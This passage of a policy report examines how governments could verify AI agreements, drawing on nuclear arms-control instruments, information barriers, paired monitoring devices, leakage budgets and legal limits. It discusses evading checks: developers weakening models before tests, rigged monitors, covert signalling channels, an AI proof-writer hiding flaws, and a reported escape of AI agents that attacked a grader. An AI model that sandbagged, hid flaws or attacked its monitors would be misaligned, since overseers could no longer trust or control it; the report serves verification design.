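Evaluating what a particular model can do doesn't verify that its developer has kept to an agreement. Suppose an agreement lets a developer use a model for automated research only if the model has passed a government test. The developer brings a model to the enclave, and it passes. The government now has good evidence about that model, but it still doesn't know which model the developer's research agents are using.

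| What the government needs to know | What a test in an enclave contributes | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score is genuine | A signed record of the software, with questions the developer hasn't seen | Code that both sides can check, and an attestation service that the developer doesn't control |
| The developer didn't weaken the model before the test | Little | Attempts to bring out hidden abilities, and records of how the developer trained the model |
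| The developer is using the tested model | A fingerprint of the tested weights, if both sides agree to release one | Matching fingerprints from working chips, or reruns of sampled answers |
| The developer has no stronger model in use | Nothing | An account of how all its chips spent their time, and a search for undeclared compute |

Even if the questions are secret, a developer that knows the test is about chemistry can make its model worse at chemistry in general. Evaluators may be able to detect this by training the model a little further to see whether the ability returns, or by examining its internal calculations. Trask and colleagues note that some high-stakes tests already require direct access to the weights for work of this kind. An enclave could provide this access without giving the evaluator a copy of the weights, but both sides would have to approve more complicated code.

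Checking that the tested model is the one in use looks easier, because the enclave could compute a fingerprint of the weights and release it with the score. The report on the Gemini tests describes no comparison between the model in the enclave and the one Google offers customers. The trial didn't need one, because it was only a trial of the method and Google had no reason to substitute another model. In an agreement with consequences, the government would have to make that comparison.

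Testing a model with reduced safeguards makes it harder to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. If the safeguards are separate filters, the developer can remove them without changing the weights. But if the developer trained them into the model, the tested version has different weights from the version in use, and so a different fingerprint, and even an honest developer would fail the comparison. The same happens when a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, or updates it after the test. The developer could register every version and show how each one came from the tested model, perhaps by letting the government recompute some of the extra training. The parties would also need a rule on how much a model could change before it had to be tested again.

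These cases show that developers and governments can build working tools without giving up their secrets. Singapore's test is the best evidence, because a government institute tested a model that Google wanted to protect, using questions that the institute itself wanted to protect. But everyone involved wanted the trial to succeed. None of the published accounts describes a red team trying to steal the weights or questions, or a developer trying to pass off one model as another.

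The developer also chose which model to offer. Developers still make that choice under CAISSI's agreements, even though these cover some unreleased models, because a government that relies on voluntary access can test only what it is given. A developer could submit an ordinary model for every test and keep a more capable one for its own research. To detect this, the government would need the right to inspect the developer's computing clusters, as well as instruments there that it could trust.

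## Building an instrument that neither side can rig

Suppose a developer lets the government put a power meter on the supply to the May cluster. The government needs to know that the meter reports the true power use and that nobody has altered it. The developer needs to know that the meter records only power use and sends out only the agreed readings. Arms control specialists call the government's assurance *authentication* and the developer's *certification*.

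Either party could satisfy itself that the meter is sound by examining it in its own laboratory for a month, but it could also alter the meter while it was there. The developer could add a circuit that lowers the readings, and the government could add a hidden transmitter. Whichever party didn't have the meter last can't be sure it is unaltered, and another round of private inspection only changes which party that is.

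Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem since the 1980s. In its disarmament research, the UK government wants both the host and the inspector to confirm that an instrument meets an agreed specification, cannot acquire sensitive information, and can perform only the agreed tasks.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to check the limit held up its ratification. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, recounts how senior scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The two governments agreed that each would set off one explosion at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured it. The United States held its test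 in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union held its test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and electronics at the surface record how fast it shortens, which depends on the size of the explosion. After the second test, the US government said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

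A cable so close to a bomb might also pick up signals that reveal something about its design. The treaty's protocol therefore sets out in detail how the host can check the visitors' equipment without getting a chance to rig it:

1. The visitors send their equipment in advance, with circuit diagrams. The host has 45 days to approve it or explain which components are unacceptable.
2. Before a test, the visitors deliver two identical sets of the main measuring equipment in sealed containers. The host chooses one set for use and adds its own seals. For the underground cables, the host first mixes the pieces of both sets at random, while the visitors watch.
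3. The host examines the other set for up to 30 days without the visitors present.
4. The host supplies a device that cuts off any signal unrelated to the measurement. Both countries must have approved that type of device, and neither may touch it unless the other is watching.
5. After the explosion, staff from both countries enter the recording station together. The visitors make two identical copies of the data, and the host picks one.

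The host can take a set apart in private, but it is never alone with the working set while the seals are off. This avoids the problem of who handles the equipment last. The host can also inspect the used equipment for 30 days after the test, so it might still find a hidden transmitter that it missed in the first inspection.

The countries had little time to use these procedures, since the Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. Monitoring a test was also easier than monitoring a data centre, because the equipment had to work for one brief, scheduled event, whereas a network tap or power meter would have to run for years.

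### An answer without the measurement

The operator of a civil nuclear plant measures its own material and sends the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemised list. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency compares such declarations with what its inspectors find on site. The comparison is useful only if the agency's evidence is independent. If the agency and the operator took readings from the same instrument, the agency would need its own copy of the signal, recorded before the operator could change it.

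Weapons material is harder to check because the readings are secret. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to develop a way of verifying material released from the two countries' weapons programmes (IAEA, 2001). The agency already had robust instruments and knew how to authenticate them, but using them normally would have shown inspectors classified information, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

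Experts from the three parties therefore designed an *information barrier*, which takes in the secret measurements and lets out only an agreed answer. Detectors for gamma rays and neutrons would examine a closed container, and the inspector would learn only whether it passed three tests:

- The container holds plutonium.
- It has no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, which is typical of weapons material.
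- The mass is above a minimum agreed for that facility.

A trusted machine that checked a compute limit without revealing the developer's figures would be the AI equivalent.

The barrier made authentication harder because inspectors couldn't see the readings. They had to test the instrument on unclassified samples that might be quite unlike the real material. A rigged instrument could measure every test sample correctly and then pass anything the host presented during the real inspection. A network tap that engineers tested only on invented workloads would have the same weakness.

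The working group considered two ways of supplying the equipment. The IAEA could build it and let the two countries review it, but a review might take 18 months. Alternatively, the countries could build several copies, and the IAEA would take one away to examine and seal the rest. The group thought this more workable, but when the initiative ended in 2002, after nearly 200 meetings, the group had not settled the question or decided what would happen if a container failed.

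The group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such inspections. The political obstacles were greater. The United States wanted to submit whole weapon components, while Russia wanted to melt its components into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA couldn't get permission from Moscow to negotiate an agreement, and new governments in both countries had other priorities. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that the two governments called the initiative a success and left the next step to separate agreements with the IAEA, which nobody negotiated. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

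### A barrier designed by two countries

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the British engineers couldn't tell their Norwegian colleagues anything about warhead design. A developer and a government would be in a similar position if they built an instrument to examine something only one of them was allowed to see.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the result, a light, battery-powered device made from standard electronic parts. It shows only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. In autumn 2012 the team tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples.

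The device has still not entered use. The two governments call it a research tool, and no treaty requires it. They also found that authenticating equipment to both parties' satisfaction and then monitoring it is slow and elaborate.

A rehearsal had already shown how easily people skip that work. In exercises in 2008 and 2009, Norwegian staff played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a weapon, and British staff played the inspectors. According to the UK government's account, the host supplied all the equipment for the secure area, and nobody authenticated it. The inspectors used an early version of the barrier four times, and each time it confirmed the presence of "plutonium". The organisers had substituted radioactive cobalt for the plutonium, so the rehearsal tested the procedures but not the measurement.

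The seals held up less well. The inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive, applied it to each of the host's seals, and photographed the random pattern so that nobody could swap a seal unnoticed. The patterns worked, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The inspectors also outnumbered the host's staff at times, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

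Both teams nevertheless reported high confidence at the end, and relations had grown friendlier as the week went on. Norway and the United Kingdom later warned that a party can mistake trust in the people it works with for confidence in the process. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in the 1988 joint experiment, even thought that its main result was meeting American physicists. Good relations between engineers would help a developer and a government agree on a design, but the tool must also work after relations have broken down.

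### Choosing among identical copies

Suppose a factory makes ten copies of the power meter. The government picks five at random to dismantle and installs one of the other five. If the developer has got into the factory and rigged some of the copies, its chances depend on how many:

| Copies rigged, out of ten | Chance that the government dismantles none of them | Chance that it dismantles none and installs one |
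|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 or more | 0% | 0% |

The developer does best by rigging a single copy, and even then it succeeds only one time in ten and gets caught half the time. The government could also cheat, so the developer should get some copies to dismantle too. If the parties choose the copies by combining random numbers, as in the gateway design for network taps, neither can control the selection. The dismantled copies never go into service, so nobody can use an inspection to rig the working meter.

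The odds of catching a rigged copy get worse as more copies go into use. If the cluster needed 100 network taps and the parties dismantled 100 out of 200, a single rigged tap would have an even chance of being installed, and that one tap might be enough to hide the traffic that mattered. Random selection therefore works better for a few meters on a building than for thousands of sensors inside it, unless a cheater would have to rig many sensors at once.

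The table also assumes that dismantling a rigged copy always reveals the flaw. If every copy had the same flaw and inspectors had a 20% chance of finding it each time, five independent inspections would all miss it about a third of the time. In practice they would probably miss it more often, because inspectors who overlook a flaw in one copy are likely to overlook it in the next.

### Making the copies worth inspecting

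Inspectors are more likely to find a flaw in a simple instrument. American guidance recommends that designers plan for authentication from the start, document every feature and open all the source code to inspection. It also recommends "blind buys", in which the purchaser doesn't tell the supplier what the parts are for. A spy agency can't easily tamper with a component without knowing which shop, or which box on the shelf, it will come from. The British and Norwegian engineers chose standard parts, which makes such purchases possible.

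Testing can't replace this kind of examination. A rigged instrument might give correct readings until it detects a particular pattern, such as an unusual sequence of power surges, and then give false ones. Testers who didn't know the pattern would be very unlikely to produce it by accident.

Software is also hard to check because people read source code, but machines run a version that a program called a compiler has translated into ones and zeros. A *reproducible build* lets both parties check the translation. Each party compiles the published source code on its own computers with an agreed compiler, then calculates the hash of the result. If both hashes match the hash of the program in the instrument, the instrument holds the software that both parties have read. Small differences in tools or settings can change the hash, as the British centre that evaluated Huawei's equipment found.

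The parties would also have to read the program out of the instrument with their own equipment, since a rigged instrument could report the expected hash. A rigged compiler could also insert the same hidden instructions for both parties. The British and Norwegian team wrote their barrier's software twice to study this sort of problem. One version is in Ada, a fairly readable language that relies on a compiler. The other is in assembly code, which is much harder to read but corresponds closely to the machine's own instructions, so there is less room for something to be added during translation.

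After installation, the parties have to prevent anyone from altering or replacing the instrument. They could use seals and cameras. Harack and colleagues suggest having the hardware answer a coded challenge every few seconds, which would leave little time to open it unnoticed. But hardware in data centres often fails for innocent reasons, so a missed reply would justify sending an inspector but wouldn't prove tampering. Repairs and software updates would have to go through the same checks as the original instrument. If each review took 18 months, as the Trilateral Initiative feared, the tool would soon be out of date.

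Before any of this, the parties should pay outsiders to attack the design. Lucid plans to let its host's red team do this. Harack and colleagues recommend developing some parts of the system either jointly, as the American and Soviet teams did, or in the open, with large prizes for anyone who finds a flaw. They expect open development to attract more scrutiny than even a great power could organise. But publishing a design also lets an attacker build a replica and practise on it in secret, and an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may value it more than the prize. Publication helps most if many independent teams look for flaws early and the real system has several layers that an attacker would have to defeat at once.

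### The case against a chip that both sides trust

The simplest arrangement would be a single processor that both parties trusted to read secret data and report the result. The 2026 low-trust system combines network taps with a sealed audit facility, and its designer thinks researchers should largely stop trying to build a trusted processor for rival states. A modern chip has billions of parts, and a saboteur can plant a flaw without adding any. Researchers have shown that changing the chemical treatment of some existing transistors is enough, and that the flaw is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

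The chip would also need other complex parts. A network tap, for example, needs a signal processor to turn pulses of light into data, and a flaw in that processor could corrupt the data before it reached the trusted chip. According to the same argument, nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Even making a supply chain secure enough for one country's own security agencies takes years.

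Supporters of trusted hardware can reply that the trusted chip doesn't have to be complicated. Harack and colleagues favour enclosing untrusted AI chips and concentrating the checks on simpler hardware at the enclosure's boundary. The guarantee processor that Ammann and Dalrymple propose would likewise monitor a powerful AI chip without replacing it. The parties could dismantle randomly chosen copies of the processor once they had a reliable way to compare a chip with its design.

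Unlike later audits, trusted hardware could also stop a breach before anyone benefits from it. With network taps and reruns, the government might discover a prohibited model only after the developer had used it for weeks. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which the hardware encrypts a newly trained model with two keys, one from each party. Neither party can use the model until it has passed the checks and the verifier has released its key. A developer that had spent heavily on the training run would have a strong reason to cooperate.

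The strength of the objection depends on who the parties are. An American company and the American government already rely on the same chipmakers for much of their work, and might reasonably accept a chip that neither could fully inspect. China would have little reason to accept the same chip from an American supplier. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists mutually trusted research on verification among the subjects the two countries could discuss.

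### Two devices that check each other

The low-trust design instead uses paired devices in the audit facility, one from each party, whose results must match before anything leaves. The only components both parties have to trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters and one-way links, which contain no computing parts. Either party could remove one of these components without notice and send it to a laboratory for testing.

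The devices would also have to rerun AI jobs, which takes powerful chips that nobody can fully inspect. The designer proposes putting a small, simple controller in charge of each chip. Suppose the developer claims that its declared model produced a certain answer to a customer's question. The controller sends the chip the model and the question but withholds the claimed answer, so a corrupted chip can't copy it to fake a match. The controller then compares the chip's answer with the claimed one.

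A similar arrangement protects messages leaving the building. The government's device might leak secrets through tiny changes in the brightness or timing of its laser, so the developer installs a converter that turns the light into an electrical signal, then back into fresh light, and sends it in batches. Because the government doesn't trust the converter, a splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the government's device, which checks that the message is unchanged.

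The developer can't get a false pass from this system unless it corrupts the government's device as well as its own. But either party can block a result by making its device disagree, and a disagreement doesn't show which device is wrong. Deliberate faults can also leak information, one bit each, so the designer wants the parties to agree on how many faults to tolerate before becoming suspicious. A third device, from a country both parties accept, might help settle disputes, but it would be another machine with access to the secrets.

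The two devices also need different components and code, because a hidden weakness in anything they share could defeat both. The controllers could be simple enough to come from different suppliers. The powerful chips are harder to vary because TSMC makes almost all of them. Hiding the claimed answer from these chips is meant to make their shared origin matter less.

No one has yet built the complete system. It avoids the hardest problem in chip inspection but requires a lot of engineering, too much to justify for a power meter in a domestic agreement. For a facility that handles two rival states' secrets, paired devices look more achievable in the next few years than a shared processor.

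### Proofs that a machine can check

Both approaches rely on small programs that must not contain mistakes. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program does what its *specification* requires. For a network tap, the specification might be that for every possible stream of packets, the tap sends the correct hash of each group and nothing else. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases that somebody tries, a proof covers every case, including any secret pattern meant to trigger a hidden function.

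Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of labor. Researchers spent roughly 20 person-years on one for seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, which they completed in 2009. AI models can now write long proofs in a form that a computer can check, which greatly reduces the labor. A joint project could reasonably expect proofs for its taps, controllers and information barriers, and could redo them after each software update.

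The models that write the proofs may belong to the developer under inspection, and an agreement might restrict what those models can do. A model could make a mistake that favours its developer or, in the worst case, hide a flaw on purpose. Nobody has to trust the author of a machine-checked proof, because the program that checks it rejects any proof with a wrong step. That program can be short, and each party can write its own.

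The specification is a more likely place to hide a flaw. If it required a tap to send the correct hashes but left out the words "and nothing else", a tap that also sent a stolen model would satisfy it. People from both parties should therefore write the specification themselves and keep it short enough to read line by line. It should cover the machine code as well as the source code, because a compiler could introduce a fault. Even a complete proof of the software would not rule out a sabotaged chip, a hidden radio or a message in the timing of the signals.

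Some of the software can't have a complete specification. A program in the audit facility might have to judge whether a job counted as prohibited research, and nobody can define that precisely enough to prove that the program is always right. The parties could prove that it sends out only "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", but they would have to test its judgement on examples, preferably ones that its developers had never seen.

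AI could also make the paired devices less independent. If the developer and the government used the same model to write their software, the two programs might have the same flaw. The government could use a model from another developer, or an open one that it runs on its own computers, and have a different model attack the result. The government would also need engineers who could understand the code without asking the company they were inspecting.

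## What the tools could leak, and what the law forbids sharing

Even a verification tool that works exactly as both parties agreed has to handle someone's secrets, and so do the people who design, install and repair it. A good design exposes as few of those secrets as possible to the tool and to those people.

| Secret | Owner | Does a checking tool need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer | Only to rerun jobs or test a model, inside a sealed machine. A fingerprint is enough to identify the model. |
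| Training methods and code | Developer | Only for claims about how a model was trained. Power meters and edge taps can do without them. |
| Prompts and answers | Customers and the developer | Only for the jobs in the sample. Taps hash the rest. |
| Cluster layout, common faults and security arrangements | Developer and its suppliers | Yes. Engineers can't design or place the tool without them. |
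| Classified test questions | Government | Only to test what a model can do. |
| Intelligence on rivals | Government | No. It can guide where inspectors look without entering the tool. |
| Knowledge of attacks | Government | Not in the tool itself, but it shapes the design. |

A wiring plan is worth far less than the model weights, but it is harder to keep out of the project and would be very useful to a burglar or hacker. Governments could also leak what they know about attacks. A government that insists on a filter for a particular cable reveals that it knows of, or fears, an attack through it. The government could instead ask for protection against a whole class of attacks, but this would require more equipment.

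Some of the developers' information is probably less secret than it looks. IFP argues that most or all frontier developers in the United States and China already understand the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would hardly change who leads. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. A joint project could make the same distinction so engineers don't spend months protecting facts that competitors already know.

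### What a verdict can carry

A pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit, the information in a single coin toss. One answer a day therefore gives at most 365 bits a year. A model with 10^12 weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. Sending it out through the verdicts would take:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.2 × 10^10 years

That is 22 billion years. Most verdicts also reveal much less than one bit, because the government already expects them. If it is 99% sure of a pass each day, the verdicts reveal about 0.08 bits a day on average, or 30 bits a year.

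A leak of a few hundred bits can still do harm if, for example, it reveals the encryption key for a stored copy of the weights. Such a key might be 256 bits long. A rigged tool that could read the key could leak it in 256 days by encoding one bit in each daily verdict, and a thief who already had the encrypted copy could then decrypt it. The tool should therefore never have access to such keys.

The developer would soon notice a tool that reported failure every other day, so a careful spy would rely on occasional faults that looked innocent. The parties can limit this by agreeing on a budget for faults. With up to three faults allowed in a year of daily checks, the spy can choose which days they fall on, and the number of possible patterns is:

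1 + 365 + 66,430 + 8,038,030 ≈ 8.1 million

Choosing among 8.1 million patterns conveys about 23 bits, nearly eight for each fault. Leaking the 256-bit key would then take 11 years. A budget of twelve faults a year would allow about 73 bits and cut the time to three and a half years. The parties could base the budget on the tool's failure rate in testing and withdraw the tool for inspection if it exceeded the budget.

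The timing of a verdict can reveal more than the verdict itself. If a tool can report at any of the 1,440 minutes in a day, the timing can convey about 10.5 bits. Releasing every verdict at noon prevents this. Written explanations can leak even more, since a 1,000-character note on a failed check can carry about 8,000 bits. Limiting explanations to a fixed list of sixteen reduces that to four bits.

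### Questions chosen to extract a secret

A government that can choose the questions can learn secret information without rigging anything. If it knows only that a training run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, it can ask whether the run was under 10^26, then raise or lower the limit depending on the answer. Nine answers would narrow the total down to within about 1%. With a good estimate of the model's size, the government could then work out how much training data the developer used, which companies usually keep secret.

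The answer to a single question, such as "Does this code use method X?", can reveal a design choice. A rival would learn whether a leading developer thought the method worth using, which could save it months of experiments.

An agreement can prevent most of this leakage by fixing the questions in advance. The tool would compare every run with the same limit and reject any other limit, so asking again about the same run would reveal nothing new. It could also give one verdict on a whole sample of jobs instead of a result for each. Separate results for 3,000 jobs a month could reveal up to 36,000 bits a year, while a single monthly verdict would reveal at most 12 bits a year.

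Fixed questions also make cheating easier, because a party can prepare work that passes them. The network-tap scheme depends partly on auditors rechecking old records with better software, which they can't do if the software never changes. The parties could set what the tool may report and how often, but allow new software once both have reviewed it. Reviewers might miss a question hidden in an update, so answers from each new version should count against the same yearly allowance.

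Bit counts also understate the value of readable answers. Chinese developers have used the outputs of American models to train models with similar abilities, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. An audit that gave the verifier full answers would provide the same kind of training material, though much less of it.

### The tool as a way in

Information can also escape through unintended routes, called *side channels*. Electronics emit radio waves and draw varying amounts of power, and a sabotaged device could use either to signal to someone outside. Radio and power lines can probably carry the most information, so jamming and power-line filters are sensible first defences.

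Even a sensor that nobody has tampered with can reveal too much. A very detailed recording from an electric current probe might show when the developer changed its training methods. The developer should therefore ask for the least frequent and least precise readings that still support the claim.

New equipment also gives hackers an entry point, and AI is making their work faster and cheaper. In a letter to congressional leaders on 1 November 2026, 35 business associations warned that advanced AI systems can find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports.

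Attackers also get these abilities soon after the leading developers do. According to Just Security, the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trailed closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. A verification device might stay in service for years, so it would have to withstand much better hacking tools than its designers tested it against.

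A verification device is an attractive target because it sits beside data that thieves want. If it has a network connection and remotely updatable software, a hacker might exploit both. This strengthens the case for one-way links and for taps that nobody can reprogram, even in a domestic agreement whose parties trust each other fairly well.

The models under inspection might attack the tool too. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. A monitor that decides whether a model may keep running resembles a grader, so its designers should expect similar attacks even if the model's developer is honest.

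Attackers could also target the archive of readable traffic that the developer keeps for random checks. Anyone who broke in could read years of customers' conversations. Keeping the archive encrypted and offline would help. A shorter retention period would also help, but it would give auditors less time to uncover old cheating.

Some proposed devices could stop chips as well as monitor them, and a hacker or an overreaching government could use one to shut down a company. Baker and colleagues advise caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce agreements, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also warn that verification could concentrate information and power, which is a reason to limit it to large-scale computing.

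People are harder to restrict than devices. Amodei wants evaluators to have employee-like access to each developer, including its training processes, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. An evaluator who sees a promising method on a whiteboard can't forget it when changing jobs. But IFP wants intelligence agencies to help developers divide up sensitive information so that fewer employees can see it. A good tool would ease this conflict, because an evaluator who can get a reliable answer from it doesn't need a login to the cluster.

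### Trade secrets, classified information and customers' data

Some sharing is illegal or risky even when both sides want it. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer can show officials a training method under a confidentiality agreement without losing that protection, but discussing it informally with a competitor's engineers could endanger it. Federal employees who reveal a company's secrets without authority can go to prison under a separate law, the Trade Secrets Act.

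The 2016 act also protects employees who tell officials in confidence about a suspected violation of the law. Breaking a voluntary pledge isn't necessarily illegal, so a whistleblower who reported secret training in breach of one might not have that protection.

Information that reaches an agency may also become public, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. The Act exempts classified information, trade secrets and confidential business information, but an agency and a company may disagree about what qualifies. Congress gave stronger protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which guarantees confidential treatment for proprietary information that companies share with the government under it, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That law covers conventional cyber threats and would not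 obviously apply to a compliance meter.

The US government also can't freely share classified information with developers. Executive Order 13526 restricts it to people whom an agency has found eligible, who have signed a non-disclosure agreement and who need it for their work. Generally, only US citizens are eligible. A developer's best network engineer might therefore have to miss a meeting about protecting a network they built. A team with clearances could turn the classified information into an unclassified engineering requirement, much as the nuclear agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs.

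Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it, unless the person is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status. Letting someone look at equipment is enough if doing so reveals the technology. A British member of a joint team might therefore need a licence to inspect part of an American cluster.

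Export rules can also change faster than engineers can build hardware. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The controls lasted 18 days, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider. A joint project would need advance permission for the technology it planned to share, or a sudden rule could bar some of the team from seeing their own work.

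Privacy law conflicts with the archive of customer traffic. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask a company to delete their data. If the developer deleted a conversation and the government later picked its hash, the developer could not produce it, which counts as a failure under the network-tap scheme.

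The GDPR makes an exception when European or national law requires a company to keep the data. A statute that required the archive might therefore solve the problem, but a voluntary pledge would not. Without such a statute, the parties would have to tolerate some deletions and limit their number, so that a cheat couldn't blame every missing record on a customer.

### Antitrust law and the proposed exemption

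A tool that one developer builds with its government raises few antitrust problems, but more arise when competing developers join. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal regardless of the reasons for them, including those that simply limit output. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

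A pact to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, according to Holland & Knight. A court would probably be more lenient toward companies that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. A good motive may not make the pact legal. In a 1978 case that the firm cites, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

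Companies can therefore build a meter together more safely than they can agree on the limit it should enforce. But even building it might involve sensitive figures. A compute check requires knowing how efficiently each company's chips run, which would help a competitor estimate that company's costs. To avoid this, each developer could give the figure to the government instead of to the other developers.

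There is some evidence that antitrust fears already prevent useful conversations. Just Security quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He said its members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. The people who wrote the article also drafted an earlier proposal for an exemption and advised the sponsors of the current bill, so they have an interest in the issue.

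Antitrust officials are less convinced. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination could protect big companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both responses. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

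These views conflict less than they seem to, because sharing a warning is different from agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that this statement is a useful model for technical exchanges but doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. New guidance also wouldn't prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law.

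Companies can ask the antitrust agencies to review a plan, but the answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection to joint ventures that notify the agencies. Just Security considers both routes unsuitable for researchers who need to act quickly. They may work better for a consortium building verification tools, since it would have formal contracts and several years of work ahead.

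In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a broader exemption, with companion sponsors in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and assistance to deal with six kinds of AI security risk. One is AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of serious harm, such as loss of human control. "Assistance" includes hardware, software, data and staff, so the exemption could plausibly cover a jointly built tool.

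Companies could also agree to delay or limit AI development if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. They would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk, though insubstantial other purposes would be allowed. A company that hoped to sell the tool might struggle to prove this. The government could still seek to stop an arrangement likely to increase the risks overall.

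The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets among the conduct that stays illegal. In the bill, that list applies only to the provision on sharing information and assistance, which also excludes exchanges of price or cost information. Companies that agreed on a delay would instead be subject to the exclusive-purpose test.

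The bill would exempt the notices from public records requests, so the public might never learn that companies had agreed to delay a product. The exemption would cover only what companies submit to the Justice Department with those notices. Engineering records that a developer gave to another agency would need separate protection. The bill would not change trade secret, export or privacy law.

Congress had not passed the exemption by the start of December. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable relayed a Bloomberg report that the Schiff–Banks text was part of that bill. But according to MeriTalk, a vote to proceed failed 50–46 in July, and the Senate had not begun debating its version of the bill by early November. The 2015 cybersecurity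 law was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it.

If the exemption isn't in the final defence bill or another law before the new Congress takes over in January, its sponsors will have to start again. A legal duty might make the exemption less necessary, because companies that separately obey the same rule don't have to make a pact. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build new models.

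### How far cryptography helps

Cryptographic methods such as hashes and zero-knowledge proofs greatly reduce what a working tool reveals. But the standard proof systems for AI still reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, because the structure of the proof depends on it. For one older type of network, researchers have hidden the architecture and left only the network's approximate size visible.

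Building the tool requires much more openness. If a rerun doesn't match, engineers can't tell from a "fail" result whether the developer cheated, a chip malfunctioned or the tool added some numbers in the wrong order. To find out, they have to compare software versions, the number of requests processed together and perhaps the model's internal calculations, all of which encryption would hide.

Engineers can do much of this work with public models and invented jobs, as OpenMined did in its 2024 pilot. But some faults appear only when a real model runs on thousands of chips, so a few government engineers would probably have to work beside the developer's staff on at least one real cluster. They would work under confidentiality agreements and with any clearances and export licences they needed. The developer could end their access once the tool worked, but would have to let some of them back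 in when it installed a new generation of chips.

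## Who would pay for, staff and operate the tools

A verification tool needs operators for years after its designers finish it. The operators replace failed parts, install new software and respond to alarms, and each of these jobs gives them some influence over what the tool reports. A developer and a government that build a tool together therefore also have to agree on who operates it.

### Four ways to run a tool

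Suppose the May cluster has a tap on its cables and a meter on its power supply. Both devices sign their reports with a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can sign a false report. The developer could run the devices and let the government audit them. The government could run them in the developer's building, or an independent body could run them for both sides. Or each side could have its own device, and a result would count only if the two devices agreed. The table shows one workable set of rules for each arrangement.

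| | Company operates, government audits | Government operates on company premises | Independent body operates | Each side runs its own device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
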